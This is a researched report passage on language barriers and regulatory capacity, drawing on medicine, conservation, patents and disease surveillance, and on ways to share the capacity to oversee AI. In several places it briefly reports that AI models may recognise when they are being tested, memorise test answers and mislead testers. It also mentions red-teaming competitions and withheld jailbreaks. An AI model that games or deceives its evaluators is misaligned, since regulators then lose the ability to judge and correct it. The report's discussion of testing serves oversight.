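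By 2022 five African regulators had reached the third level. Four of them, in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania, work largely in English, and the fifth is in Egypt. This is only weak evidence that English helps, because the regulators in Liberia, Sierra Leone and the Gambia also work in English and had not reached that level. The study included no English-speaking countries for comparison.

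Alfonso and colleagues expect that more assessors who are fluent in French, Spanish and Portuguese would lead to better records, training and decisions, but they did not test this. Their cost estimates suggest that money is the larger problem. The ten regulators needed 1,603 improvements at an estimated cost of $60 million, two thirds of it for equipment, recruitment and buildings. Eight of the ten countries had no estimates for those items, so the true share is probably higher.

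Translation looks cheap compared with running a course. In the study, translation was priced at $240 per 1,000 words and a five-day course for 15 people at $30,000. For the price of one course, a regulator could translate 125,000 words, which is more than most safety reports contain.

Researchers also know less about the regulators most likely to have trouble with English. A survey of African drug regulators, *The process of ratifying the treaty to establish the African Medicines Agency*, left out Angola, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, and São Tomé and Príncipe because the researchers could not translate the questions and answers to and from Portuguese. Its results therefore would not show any difficulty that officials in those countries had with English documents.

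Training in the right language seems to work. *From barrier to enabler* describes a Yale University programme that taught leadership and management to people who run immunisation services. The programme adapted its courses with regional partners, and 40 of the 100 participants came from French-speaking countries. In the first three groups, skill changes did not differ between participants from French-speaking and English-speaking countries, though with so few people the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

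*Establishing communities of practice to improve health policy* describes a West African health-policy network of 36 members from six countries, in which the divide between English and French speakers hindered cooperation between countries. The network used a bilingual office in Accra to pass on messages, and simultaneous interpretation helped at meetings. These are the network's own observations, and they don't show whether policies suffered.

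#### English standards, local inspections

JACIE, a Barcelona-based scheme for inspecting hospitals that transplant blood and bone marrow cells, has found a practical way to work in several languages. By 2017 it had carried out more than 530 inspections in 25 countries with the help of about 260 volunteer inspectors. Snowden, McGrath and colleagues (2017), in *JACIE accreditation for blood and marrow transplantation*, explain how it divides the work between English and local languages.

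JACIE's standards are in English. Inspectors also write their reports in English, which lets a central group of specialists review them, but they usually conduct their visits in the local language. A hospital has to translate some of its documents into English only when JACIE can't find inspectors who know its language. In most countries, a national representative also helps hospitals interpret the standards.

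JACIE assumes that doctors and senior scientists can read the standards in English, but Snowden and colleagues accept that many nurses and patients can't. National medical societies and others have translated the standards into languages such as Spanish, French and Turkish. JACIE decided early on not to produce translations itself because of the cost and the risk that they would contain errors or fall behind the original. It allows others to translate the standards, but the English text remains the reference version.

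Studies using a European transplant registry found that survival improved and fewer patients died from the procedure as JACIE accreditation spread. Nobody compared the results by language, so they show only that a scheme based on English-language standards can work in many countries. Several people who helped run JACIE or its parent society also co-wrote the paper, so they had a reason to present the scheme favourably. European transplant centres are also well-funded hospitals with highly trained staff, and a new AI authority with three officials might find the same arrangement much harder.

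### Better evidence of cause and effect

A US law passed around 2000 helped researchers separate the effects of language from those of money and training. Before the law, when a Japanese company sought a patent in both Japan and the United States, its application appeared in Japanese after 18 months, but the English version became public only when the US patent office granted the patent. The law led the US office to publish applications in English after 18 months as well.

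Higham and Nagaoka (2022), in *Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion*, compared how soon American and Japanese inventors first cited these patents before and after the change. After the change, the Americans started citing them significantly sooner relative to the Japanese. This did not happen with patents that the companies had also filed in Europe, where an English version was already available after 18 months, so it is hard to explain the result by a general growth of American interest in Japanese technology. A later summary of the research, with the same title, attributes almost half of the Americans' delay relative to the Japanese to language.

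Nearly all the gain went to small firms and to firms with little business in Japan. Large firms and those that already sold there probably had enough money or enough at stake to get translations earlier. The language barrier therefore mattered most to firms that lacked the money or the motive to pay for translation.

This evidence applies only indirectly to regulators. Citations are an imperfect sign of what inventors have read, and officials are looking for faults rather than ideas. The effect on officials could also be smaller, because many AI officials can read some English, whereas few American inventors could read any Japanese.

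A second patent study, *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, looked at machine translation. In September 2013 Google added Chinese patents to its search service, with automatic English translations. The study used this as a natural experiment, comparing the Chinese patents with Korean ones, which Google translated later. Inventors cited the Chinese patents more often after the change, and the effect was especially strong for small firms. Higham and Nagaoka object that the study covered five years on either side of the change, when Chinese inventions were also improving, so better inventions may account for some of the increase. But both studies found the largest benefit among small firms, which makes it more likely that translation helped.

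#### Japan's translated manuals

Japan's government translated technical knowledge on a much larger scale in the nineteenth century. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses library catalogues to count technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and just 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese did not have many more, but by 1890 it had more technical books than any language except English and French.

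Japanese had no words for many Western machines, so translators first had to agree on new ones. They made them from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. "Telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". A government institute published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with more technical vocabulary followed in 1871. Government employees made up 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, since others could paraphrase them and sell the result.

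To test whether the books affected industry, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's English manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The closer the match, the more useful British technology was to the industry, so textiles scored high and charcoal scored low. They then compared these scores with each industry's growth from 1880 to 1910.

Japanese industries that could use more of the British knowledge grew faster. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between industries, was associated with export growth 12 percentage points higher each year and productivity growth 1.2 points higher. The pattern appeared in Japan only from about 1890, after the books had become widely available. It also appeared, more weakly, in places where people spoke English, French, German or Italian, but on average not in countries that lacked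 technical books in their own languages.

This is strong evidence for a historical study, but translation was only part of what Japan did. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, sent students abroad, made primary school compulsory and introduced a land tax that helped pay for it all. Juhász and colleagues note that many important reforms were in place by 1875, while manufacturing's share of exports started rising only after 1883. But education takes time to affect industry, and children who started school in the early 1870s would have reached working age in the 1880s, just as the books appeared. Foreign instructors would also have been most useful in the industries that relied most on British technology. Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary for industrial growth but was not sufficient.

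Alongside its translations, Japan taught engineers in English, from British manuals, at its Imperial College of Engineering. An earlier study that Juhász and colleagues cite found that cotton mills with a college-educated engineer were more productive. A country could do the same for AI by training a small number of specialists who read English well and translating the most useful material for everyone else.

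### How far this carries over to AI

None of these studies observed an AI regulator, so their percentages may not hold for AI officials. For example, the fact that 13 Spanish park directors had trouble with English doesn't show that half of AI officials do. It is more useful to ask which conditions in these studies also apply to AI regulators.

AI changes faster than most of these fields, so delays do more harm. JACIE revises its standards only every three years, yet it considered it impractical to keep translations up to date. An AI developer may replace a model within months. If an official in Hanoi learns a year late that models can detect when they are being tested, the authority may already have approved several products based on misleading results.

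Officials who oversee AI also have fewer sources in their own languages than conservation officials do. Colombia's biodiversity report could draw on a large Spanish-language literature about the country's rivers and forests. Nearly all technical research on AI safety is in English, so officials in Lima who avoided English papers would have little else to read. Chinese officials have more to read in their own language, at least on policy. For most others, the shortage of sources makes the language barrier higher in AI than in conservation.

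It is less clear how well AI officials read English. Engineers recruited for AI work have probably used English-language software manuals and courses for years, and might find English papers easy, as most of the biodiversity authors did. A consumer-protection lawyer who takes on AI as an extra duty might be more like the Spanish directors. Many authorities will have both, and the lawyer may be the one who decides.

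Translation tools are the strongest reason to expect a smaller effect in AI. When Amano and colleagues surveyed report authors in 2020 and 2021, most respondents seldom used machine translation. About half said it helped them understand English sources, and those who found it unhelpful mainly blamed its quality. In the patent study, firms without the money or motive to commission a translation had to wait for the English text. Now that machine translation is much better and costs very little, an official is closer to the position of the large firms, which could commission translations.

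Machine translation helps less with finding documents. Only about a quarter of the biodiversity authors said it helped them search, while about half said a title and abstract in another language would. Translating the whole paper offered almost no further benefit for searching. Developers and researchers could provide translated titles and abstracts at little cost, and an official in Lima could at least use Spanish abstracts to decide which papers were worth translating in full.

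Cheap translation also can't make up for a lack of training or staff, which seemed to matter more than language for both the veterinarians and the African drug regulators.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of language. Researchers could give 100 officials the same safety report, with half chosen at random to read it in English and the rest in their own language. The report would contain deliberate faults, such as a sample that was too small or a test that the model might have recognised. Random assignment would make the two groups roughly equal in training, so if the English readers missed more faults, language would be the likely reason. If both groups missed most of the faults, the officials would need training more urgently than translation.

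## In other sciences, what do international bodies miss when evidence is not in English?

International bodies that rely on English sources miss a lot of local evidence, at least in conservation. In medicine, leaving out trials in other languages usually seems to make little difference to a review's overall result. Language has delayed warnings about disease outbreaks, but with bird flu and SARS, poor official reporting probably mattered at least as much.

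### What conservation reviews leave out

In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (2021), Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues looked for non-English studies that tested whether a conservation measure, such as closing a cave to tourists, works. Thirty-eight native speakers of 16 languages screened 419,679 papers in 326 journals and found 1,234 such studies. An existing database of English-language studies, chosen by the same criteria, held 4,412. More than a fifth of the combined studies were not in English.

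The table shows how much the additional studies widened the evidence. The researchers measured the area covered by dividing the map into squares of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude and counting those with at least one study.

| Subject | Studies in English | Studies in other languages | Increase in area covered | Additional species covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 284 | 53 | 12% | 9 (5% increase) |
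| Birds | 1,115 | 247 | 16% | 217 (32% increase) |
| Mammals | 1,154 | 161 | 12% | 64 (9% increase) |
| All conservation studies | 4,412 | 1,234 | 25% | not calculated |

A species counts as covered if even one study includes it, and that study may be weak. Studies in 10 of the 16 languages were significantly more likely than those in English to use less reliable designs. In the weakest design, researchers measure a site only after the conservation work, with no earlier measurement or untreated site for comparison. Studies in Spanish and Portuguese were about as well designed as those in English, and 25 of the Portuguese ones were randomised trials.

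A reviewer who accepts only strong designs would discard many of the additional studies, but for some species and places they may be the only evidence, and research on other animals elsewhere would be a poor substitute. One Spanish-language study tested whether guard dogs could reduce conflict between poor livestock farmers in Patagonia and wild predators, including the endangered Andean mountain cat. A Japanese study reported that relocation had worked for Blakiston's fish owl, another endangered species.

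The team also had to screen about 340 papers for every relevant one, and left out Swedish and Dutch because it could not find native speakers willing to help. The search covered only peer-reviewed journals, so it missed the government reports and theses that national officials often cite. Amano and colleagues warn that even using all the available studies would leave large gaps in tropical Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America.

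### The 3.4% in global assessments

Governments get their main international summaries of research on nature from IPBES, a body backed by the United Nations. Only 3.4% of the references in its reports are in languages other than English, according to The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The role of non-English-language science in biodiversity assessments* (2023). In the national biodiversity reports described earlier, an average of 65% of references were in other languages.

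That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the 65% is probably higher than is typical, and a global assessment has good reason to cite worldwide studies, which are mostly in English. Comparing IPBES with the available research is fairer. In their 2016 paper, Amano and colleagues found that 36% of documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014 were not in English. IPBES's 3.4% is far below both that figure and the 22% for studies that tested conservation measures. Still, a low share of citations doesn't show that any of IPBES's conclusions are wrong.

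International bodies miss this research partly because it is hard to find. Of 95 Spanish-language documents that Amano and colleagues checked, 46 had neither a title nor an abstract in English. Even an English title may not help. Amano had published six papers in Japanese with English titles, and Google Scholar searches for those titles found only two of them.

The choice of database also affects how much non-English evidence a search finds. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* (Chowdhury, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) found 11,148 conservation articles in a Chinese database but only 803 in Chinese in Scopus, a large international index. Some of the difference reflects quality, since a higher proportion of the Scopus articles were peer-reviewed. The problem is unlikely to disappear as more scientists switch to English, because the number of conservation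 articles rose between 1980 and 2018 in 12 of the 15 other languages studied, at about the same rate as in English.

International conservation assessments can leave out evidence that is not in English. In 2016 the latest estimates of the fairy pitta's population in Taiwan were available only in Chinese, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature had not used them in its global assessment of the bird, a species of conservation concern.

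### Do the missing studies change the answer?

Medical researchers have looked more closely at whether studies in other languages change conclusions. They rely on systematic reviews, which try to find every good study of a question, and meta-analyses, which combine the results into one estimate. Many reviewers search only for studies in English. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* cites a sample of 300 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Of these, 27% explicitly excluded studies in other languages, and only 15% included any.

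Reviewers who search for studies in languages other than English often find few. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examined 129 meta-analyses in child health. All but one of the reviews had searched for studies in other languages, but only 15 included any. Such studies made up 34 of the 780 included (4.4%), and 28 of them were about acute respiratory infections. The 34 meta-analyses on child development included none.

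Leaving out studies that are not in English may not matter much. *Expediting systematic reviews* reports that Moher and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated treatment effects between meta-analyses that restricted languages and those that did not. Germany's IQWiG, an institute that assesses medical treatments, has acted on a similar view by searching, since September 2018, only for publications with a full text in English or German. An analysis of its earlier assessments is titled *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (HTA stands for health technology assessment).

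Other evidence, however, suggests that leaving out non-English studies can bias a review. Amano and colleagues raise the concern that researchers are more likely to publish positive or statistically significant results in English, citing a 1997 comparison by Egger and colleagues of trials published in English and German. A review limited to English could then make a treatment look better than it is. In ecology, Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Konno and colleagues showing that results can differ systematically between studies in English and those in other languages, which can bias a meta-analysis.

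However, the bias can also make treatments look less effective. According to *Expediting systematic reviews*, Jüni and colleagues found that leaving out trials in other languages made the estimated benefits smaller. Reviewers can't apply a standard correction for searching only in English, because the effect depends on the subject and on whether studies in one language are better designed than those in another. In medicine, some comparisons have found better designs in English-language studies, while others have found no difference.

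The evidence that language rarely matters in medicine is fairly strong for treatments with many published trials. A drug usually works much the same way in Lima as in London, so a good English-language trial is useful in both places. The evidence is less reassuring for questions that few people have studied. Half of the child-health meta-analyses contained three studies or fewer, and adding one more could change the result. An average over many reviews can also hide changes in a few of them, especially if some estimates go up and others go down.

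### Bird flu in pigs

In January 2004 Chinese researchers reported in a Chinese-language veterinary journal that the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected pigs. H5N1 did not spread easily among people, but pigs can also catch human flu. If a pig had both viruses, they could exchange genes and produce a strain that spread easily from person to person. In Vietnam and Thailand that year, H5N1 had killed 26 of the 37 people reported to have caught it.

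Neither the World Health Organization (WHO) nor the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) knew about the paper when it came out. A second paper, in May, also attracted no attention abroad. The findings became widely known only when one of the researchers, Chen Hualan, presented them at a conference in Beijing on 20 August (Cyranoski, 2004, *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*). The WHO and FAO then hurried to get the papers translated.

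The abstract of the January paper ended by calling for "urgent attention" to preparing for a pandemic. eFeedLink (2004), a trade publication, reported that the journal printed short abstracts in English. So an official abroad could probably have read the warning in English months earlier, but only by checking a Chinese veterinary journal. Translating the full text would not have helped until somebody knew the paper existed.

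Language was not the only cause of the delay. China's government said it had already made the finding public, while the FAO said it had received no official report, according to CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004). A direct notice to the FAO, even in Chinese, would have avoided most of the delay. No pandemic followed, so the seven-month delay seems to have done little harm, though nobody could have known that in January.

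### SARS and the translated headlines

SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002 and eventually killed 774 people. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches the news for signs of outbreaks, found reports from the province on 27 November. The WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March 2003.

GPHIN had recently begun to monitor Chinese sources, but it could present information only in English and French. Peterson (2008), in *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, writes that its analysts translated only the titles of some Chinese articles and emailed the originals to users. GPHIN's first report in English on the outbreak of "atypical pneumonia" came on 21 January, two months after the first reports in Chinese. These details need some caution because Peterson's account is a draft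 chronology for teaching, and the official American chronology it draws on does not include them.

Faster translation might not have brought the alert forward by much, because the WHO already knew something was happening. A presentation by WHO official David Heymann (2003) describes the November report as an unofficial account of a respiratory illness for which the government recommended isolating anyone with symptoms. The WHO asked China about the outbreak on 5 and 11 December. China replied with data on 23 virus samples, all but one of them ordinary influenza B, which reassured the WHO.

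The data may well have been accurate. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, explain that Guangdong probably had two outbreaks at once, one of influenza and one of SARS. A full translation of the November articles could have led readers to the same wrong diagnosis. Both men worked for the WHO, so they had reason to defend its response, but the GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, gives a similar account. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (GAO, 2004) attributes the late alert to scientific uncertainty and China's lack of cooperation. In January, provincial officials wrote a detailed report on how the disease spread but did not share it with the WHO. Chinese authorities also kept WHO investigators out of Guangdong until April.

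A Chinese-language warning got through more quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2019 a colleague in Taiwan sent Pollack, a moderator at the outbreak-news email service ProMED, a Chinese social media report about an outbreak in Wuhan. As ProMED (2023) recounts, Pollack and others spent the next hour and a half looking for a second source. In its post of 30 December, ProMED asked readers for more information. An American AI system also issued an alert at about the same time, but rated the outbreak only 3 out of 5 for seriousness. The colleague in Taiwan could read the report, saw that it mattered and knew whom to tell.

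### Which of these does AI resemble?

General findings about AI models are most like drug trial results. If researchers in Berkeley show that a model can recognise when it is being tested, the finding also matters to an authority in Hanoi, and other researchers can often repeat the experiment within days. Most technical research on AI safety is in English, so an international assessment that searched only in English would probably miss little about how models work in general.

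Small specialities are an exception. There are so few papers on controlling untrustworthy models, for example, that one overlooked paper could change a review's conclusions, as in the smallest medical reviews.

Local harms are more like the conservation cases. Fraud through the payment service bKash mainly affects people in Bangladesh, and the people who understand it best may well write in Bengali. The Cusco researcher's Spanish-language report on dangerous medical advice in Quechua could be the only report on that problem. But a local finding about AI may be useful much further away than one about owls, because people in many countries use the same model. Bad advice in Quechua would be a reason to check the model's advice in Aymara and other languages with little digital text.

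Researchers could count how many references in the International AI Safety Report are in each language, as others have done for IPBES. If as few as 3.4% were not in English, that would be less worrying than it is for IPBES, because more of the research on AI is in English. It would be more serious if the missing sources were mainly about harms in particular countries.

### Reports of AI incidents

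Some organisations collect reports of AI systems causing harm, much as GPHIN collects reports of disease. GPHIN's early record suggests that these organisations could learn a lot from English-language news. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* reports that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of 578 outbreaks that the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. The outbreaks were in 132 countries, and GPHIN was then using mostly English sources, with some French.

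But the 578 outbreaks are only those the WHO eventually heard about and confirmed. Any that went unnoticed abroad aren't counted, so we can't tell from the 56% how many a mostly English search missed.

An AI incident database that relied on English-language news would have a similar weakness. It would probably record a failure that closed a large hospital in Lima, because international news agencies would cover it. It would be much less likely to record that a chat assistant had told a Quechua-speaking farmer to take the wrong dose of an antibiotic. The farmer might tell a nurse, who might treat the problem without reporting it. In that case, searching in Spanish or Quechua wouldn't find the incident either.

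A database's list of languages is also only a rough guide to what its staff read. GPHIN listed Chinese in 2002, but its analysts were translating only some headlines. *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* describes a later version that covered nine languages and had people sort the reports. Anyone who relies on an AI incident database should therefore find out whether its staff read whole reports in each language, and whether anyone in the countries concerned sends them information.

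Machine translation has made a broad search much cheaper. The short test items described earlier cost at most about half a cent each to translate, and at that rate 419,679 abstracts would cost about $2,100. Real abstracts are longer, so the cost would be higher, but still small for an international body. Staff would still need to know which local journals and news sites to search, and somebody would have to check the important translations.

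Even good translations can't remove differences in how countries report incidents, a problem the *Qiushi* essay also raised. If one country records a harmful answer as a medical incident and another as a consumer complaint, a database may not connect the two, even if both reports are in English.

Weak study designs should be less of an obstacle for reports of AI harms than for conservation studies. Repeating a test of owl relocation could take years, but a developer could ask its model the Cusco researcher's questions the same afternoon. So a report based on only 20 questions could be worth following up if it included the original Quechua wording and named the exact version of the model.

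## How can the capacity to oversee AI be shared more widely?

A small authority can rely on another regulator's assessment, test models jointly with other governments, use international scientific reports, or train its own people. Joint testing has given evaluators the most practical help so far. Relying on another regulator's assessment could save the most work, but nobody yet assesses AI models fully and regularly enough to make that safe. Whichever approach an authority chooses, it needs a few people who can judge what they receive.

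| Approach | How it works | Delivered by late 2026 | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | One regulator bases its decision on another's assessment but keeps legal responsibility | Routine for medicines; apparently no formal scheme for advanced AI models | Little for the authority that relies; a lot for whoever does the original assessment | Passes on the original assessor's mistakes |
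| Joint testing | Institutes divide up a test and compare results | Joint tests and common guidance | Staff time, translators and graders | Few countries belong |
| Shared scientific assessment | Experts from many countries summarise research for governments | Two international reports in 2026 | Experts' time, a secretariat, translation | Too general to settle a decision about one product |
| Local capacity | Courses and research networks build up local expertise | Active networks, some local tests, and a Chinese pledge of 5,000 training places | Years of teaching and salaries | Trained people may leave |

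### Relying on another regulator's assessment

Small drug regulators seldom repeat all of a large agency's work. Suppose the European Medicines Agency has assessed a malaria medicine, and the manufacturer now wants to sell it in Mozambique. Mozambique's regulator can read the European assessment instead of reanalysing years of trial data. It can then concentrate on local matters, such as whether the tablets will keep in tropical heat and whether the leaflet is in Portuguese.

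The WHO runs a similar arrangement for medicines it has assessed itself. With the manufacturer's consent, it gives national authorities its full assessment and inspection reports. The authorities agree to keep the reports confidential and aim to decide on the medicine within 90 days, though they can still refuse it.

The authority does not trust the larger agency blindly. It sees the reasons for the agency's conclusion and checks that the medicine has the same ingredients and comes from the same factory. It remains answerable for the decision in its own country, and it watches for side effects afterwards, so it may catch problems the larger agency missed.

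Relying on another country's safety checks can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Foreign authorities largely accepted the aircraft's American certification, but the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European regulators then did their own review before they let the aircraft fly again.

An AI authority could easily end up in the same position. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI has no equivalent of the standardised outside assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An official in Lima who trusted a foreign institute might therefore be trusting the developer without realising it. Most institutes also don't approve or reject models, so the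 official couldn't adopt a foreign approval and would have to decide from the institute's findings.

#### What an AI version would need

Published methods matter because small technical choices can change a score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a trial in October and November 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and limited their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

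On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when tested by the American team, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The scores differed because the American team chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. All three scores are correct, but a low-effort test of a dangerous ability could make a model look safer than it is. A regulator that saw only the final score could not tell how much effort the testers had made.

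The regulator also needs the full report, or as much of it as is safe to share. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an update from the British AI Security Institute, summarises a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks and questions about weapons. A foreign regulator might be able to see some of that material under confidentiality agreements like the WHO's, if the developer and the institute both consented.

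It is harder to confirm that two countries are dealing with the same AI product than with the same medicine. A developer can change a model or its filters overnight, and may offer different versions in different countries. The test report would have to name the exact version and state whether the testers examined the model alone or the finished product. The developer would then have to tell every authority relying on it about later changes.

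The last requirement is local tests. A British finding about a model's knowledge of biology would probably hold in Peru, although the model's safeguards might fail when somebody asks in Quechua. A British test of medical advice in English would be a much poorer guide to the model's advice in Quechua. The authority could accept the British findings on biology for now and spend its own money on the 200 medicine questions described earlier.

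An authority that relied on a foreign institute's tests would still need someone who can follow a technical report, and the African drug regulators described earlier show that even established agencies may lack enough qualified staff. The authority would also have little influence over what the institute tested. Britain's institute, for example, has much more reason to study cyberattacks on Britain than antibiotics in Cusco.

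### Testing together

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a rich economy. No member is from Latin America.

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The network's new name may signal less interest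 in deciding which risks governments should act on, but members can still measure dangerous behaviour.

The 2024 trial was mainly a rehearsal. Its three tests were public, and two were probably already too easy to separate good models from better ones. Technical staff met every week, tried two software packages and worked out why the packages' results differed. The network then moved on to the larger test in ten languages.

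In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, and the network completed its first guidance on good practice. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, keep records, and find errors. The guidance is for outside evaluators in general, so a university in Bolivia can use it even though Bolivia isn't a member.

#### What a smaller institute gains

Because participants in the ten-language exercise shared prompts and methods, Kenya's institute could compare its Kiswahili results with those from better-funded institutes. It could also learn from other teams' mistakes, which published papers often leave out.

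Sharing capacity more widely also helps the larger institutes. In the 2024 trial, the American institute tested Llama in 14 languages but gave it worked examples only in English. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help make the test fairer, for instance by writing examples in each language. Without that help, an institute may partly be measuring how well the model switches between languages.

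A paper by the French institute, which the AISI update also summarises, advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then run a quick, simple test and look deeper only if it shows signs of a problem. The Andean authority, for example, might decide in advance how many dangerous answers in Quechua would lead it to restrict the product. If no result would make it act, it could skip the test and save the money.

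The network doesn't seem to publish a budget. Its members contribute mostly staff time, and the ten-language test also required thousands of translations and people to grade the answers. A country with three AI officials might not be able to spare one for weekly calls, even if membership were free.

Politics is another limit. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, along with rigorous measurement. Other members presumably pursue their own interests. These interests could influence which dangers the network studies and which countries it admits, though they need not distort a mathematics score.

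### Shared scientific assessment

The International AI Safety Report comes from one of two international groups that summarise the science for governments. The first edition came out in January 2025, after an interim version in 2024, and the second in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content.

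The governments that commissioned the series met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. They included Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines, but not Peru, Mozambique or Vietnam.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more geographically diverse. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, to serve from February 2026 to February 2029. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members are from Africa and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean.

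Some panel members work outside the country they are listed under. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. They may know conditions in their home countries well, but their membership doesn't show that those countries have strong research centres.

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, paid for the work or supported it in kind. According to United Nations (2026), the release date was 1 July and the panel would present its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

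#### What the reports offer a regulator

A good summary saves an official from reading hundreds of papers. The UN panel cites 386 sources, and in a short section on measurement it warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, recognise when someone is testing them, and mislead the tester. In an afternoon, an official in Maputo could turn those warnings into three questions for a developer.

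The panel also concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

But having diverse members doesn't make up for missing research. The panel found that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich countries and English-language settings. An expert from Senegal may notice what an American study leaves out, but can't fill the gap if nobody has done a similar study in Senegal. At least two of the panel's references are in Russian, so its search went beyond English to some extent.

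The two reports are also not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report when it writes that assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. A regulator that finds this claim in both reports should not count it as two separate findings.

Both main reports are in English. An earlier edition of the safety report, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, has executive summaries in French, Russian and other languages. Summaries help ministers, but an official who has to judge a test needs the details in the main text. Even a full translation into the UN's six official languages would leave out Portuguese and Vietnamese, although machine translation now makes it easier to fill such gaps.

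Little public evidence shows that governments have used either report to make a decision. Australia's government publishes a page on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues and names its representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The page helps people find the report but doesn't show that the report changed a rule or a purchase. The UN panel has had only five months to influence anyone, and its mandate prevents it from recommending particular policies.

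An annual report will also miss many new models. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects, which should help. But it isn't either group's job to tell the Andean authority whether version 5.2 of a particular assistant gives safe advice in Quechua.

### Training and regional networks

Africa and Latin America already have research networks that could supply people for safety testing. Masakhane has more than 2,000 African researchers who work on technology for African languages. They argue that communities should own the data about their languages and decide how others use it. The Deep Learning Indaba, another African network, has held annual meetings on machine learning since 2017, and Khipu has brought together Latin American researchers since 2019.

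These groups mostly teach people to build AI, not to regulate it, but the skills overlap. Someone who has collected reliable Hausa text and argued with colleagues about its meaning has already done much of what a Hausa safety test requires.

Some projects now test safety directly. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes UbuntuGuard, for which 155 specialists in six African countries wrote questions designed to make models misbehave. In March 2026 the mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, which runs data science competitions, invited people to attack models in African languages and in mixtures of languages. The results will contribute to a reusable test.

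South-East Asia has a strong organiser in Singapore. Its government held a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages and found more than 1,000. A competition like this finds many faults quickly, but it can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the participants choose what to try.

Less of this work seems to be public in Latin America, at least on safety. A regional team might suit the Andes well, since Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador all have many Quechua speakers and could share the cost of a test in Quechua. The team would need writers from each country, because the varieties of Quechua differ and a question written in Cusco might sound unnatural to an Ecuadorian speaker.

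#### Where trainees go

There seem to be no published figures on how many people who train in AI safety in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia later move abroad. The MATS figures described earlier measure only how many fellows stay in the field. By that measure, a trainee from Nairobi who joined a company in San Francisco would count as a success, even though Kenya's regulator would not benefit.

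Emigration can raise the cost of training for each person who stays. The five-day course in the African drug study averaged $2,000 a person. If half the participants left the country, that would come to $4,000 for each one who stayed. If a two-year degree cost $40,000 a person, the same rate of emigration would raise the cost to $80,000, and the country would have waited two years.

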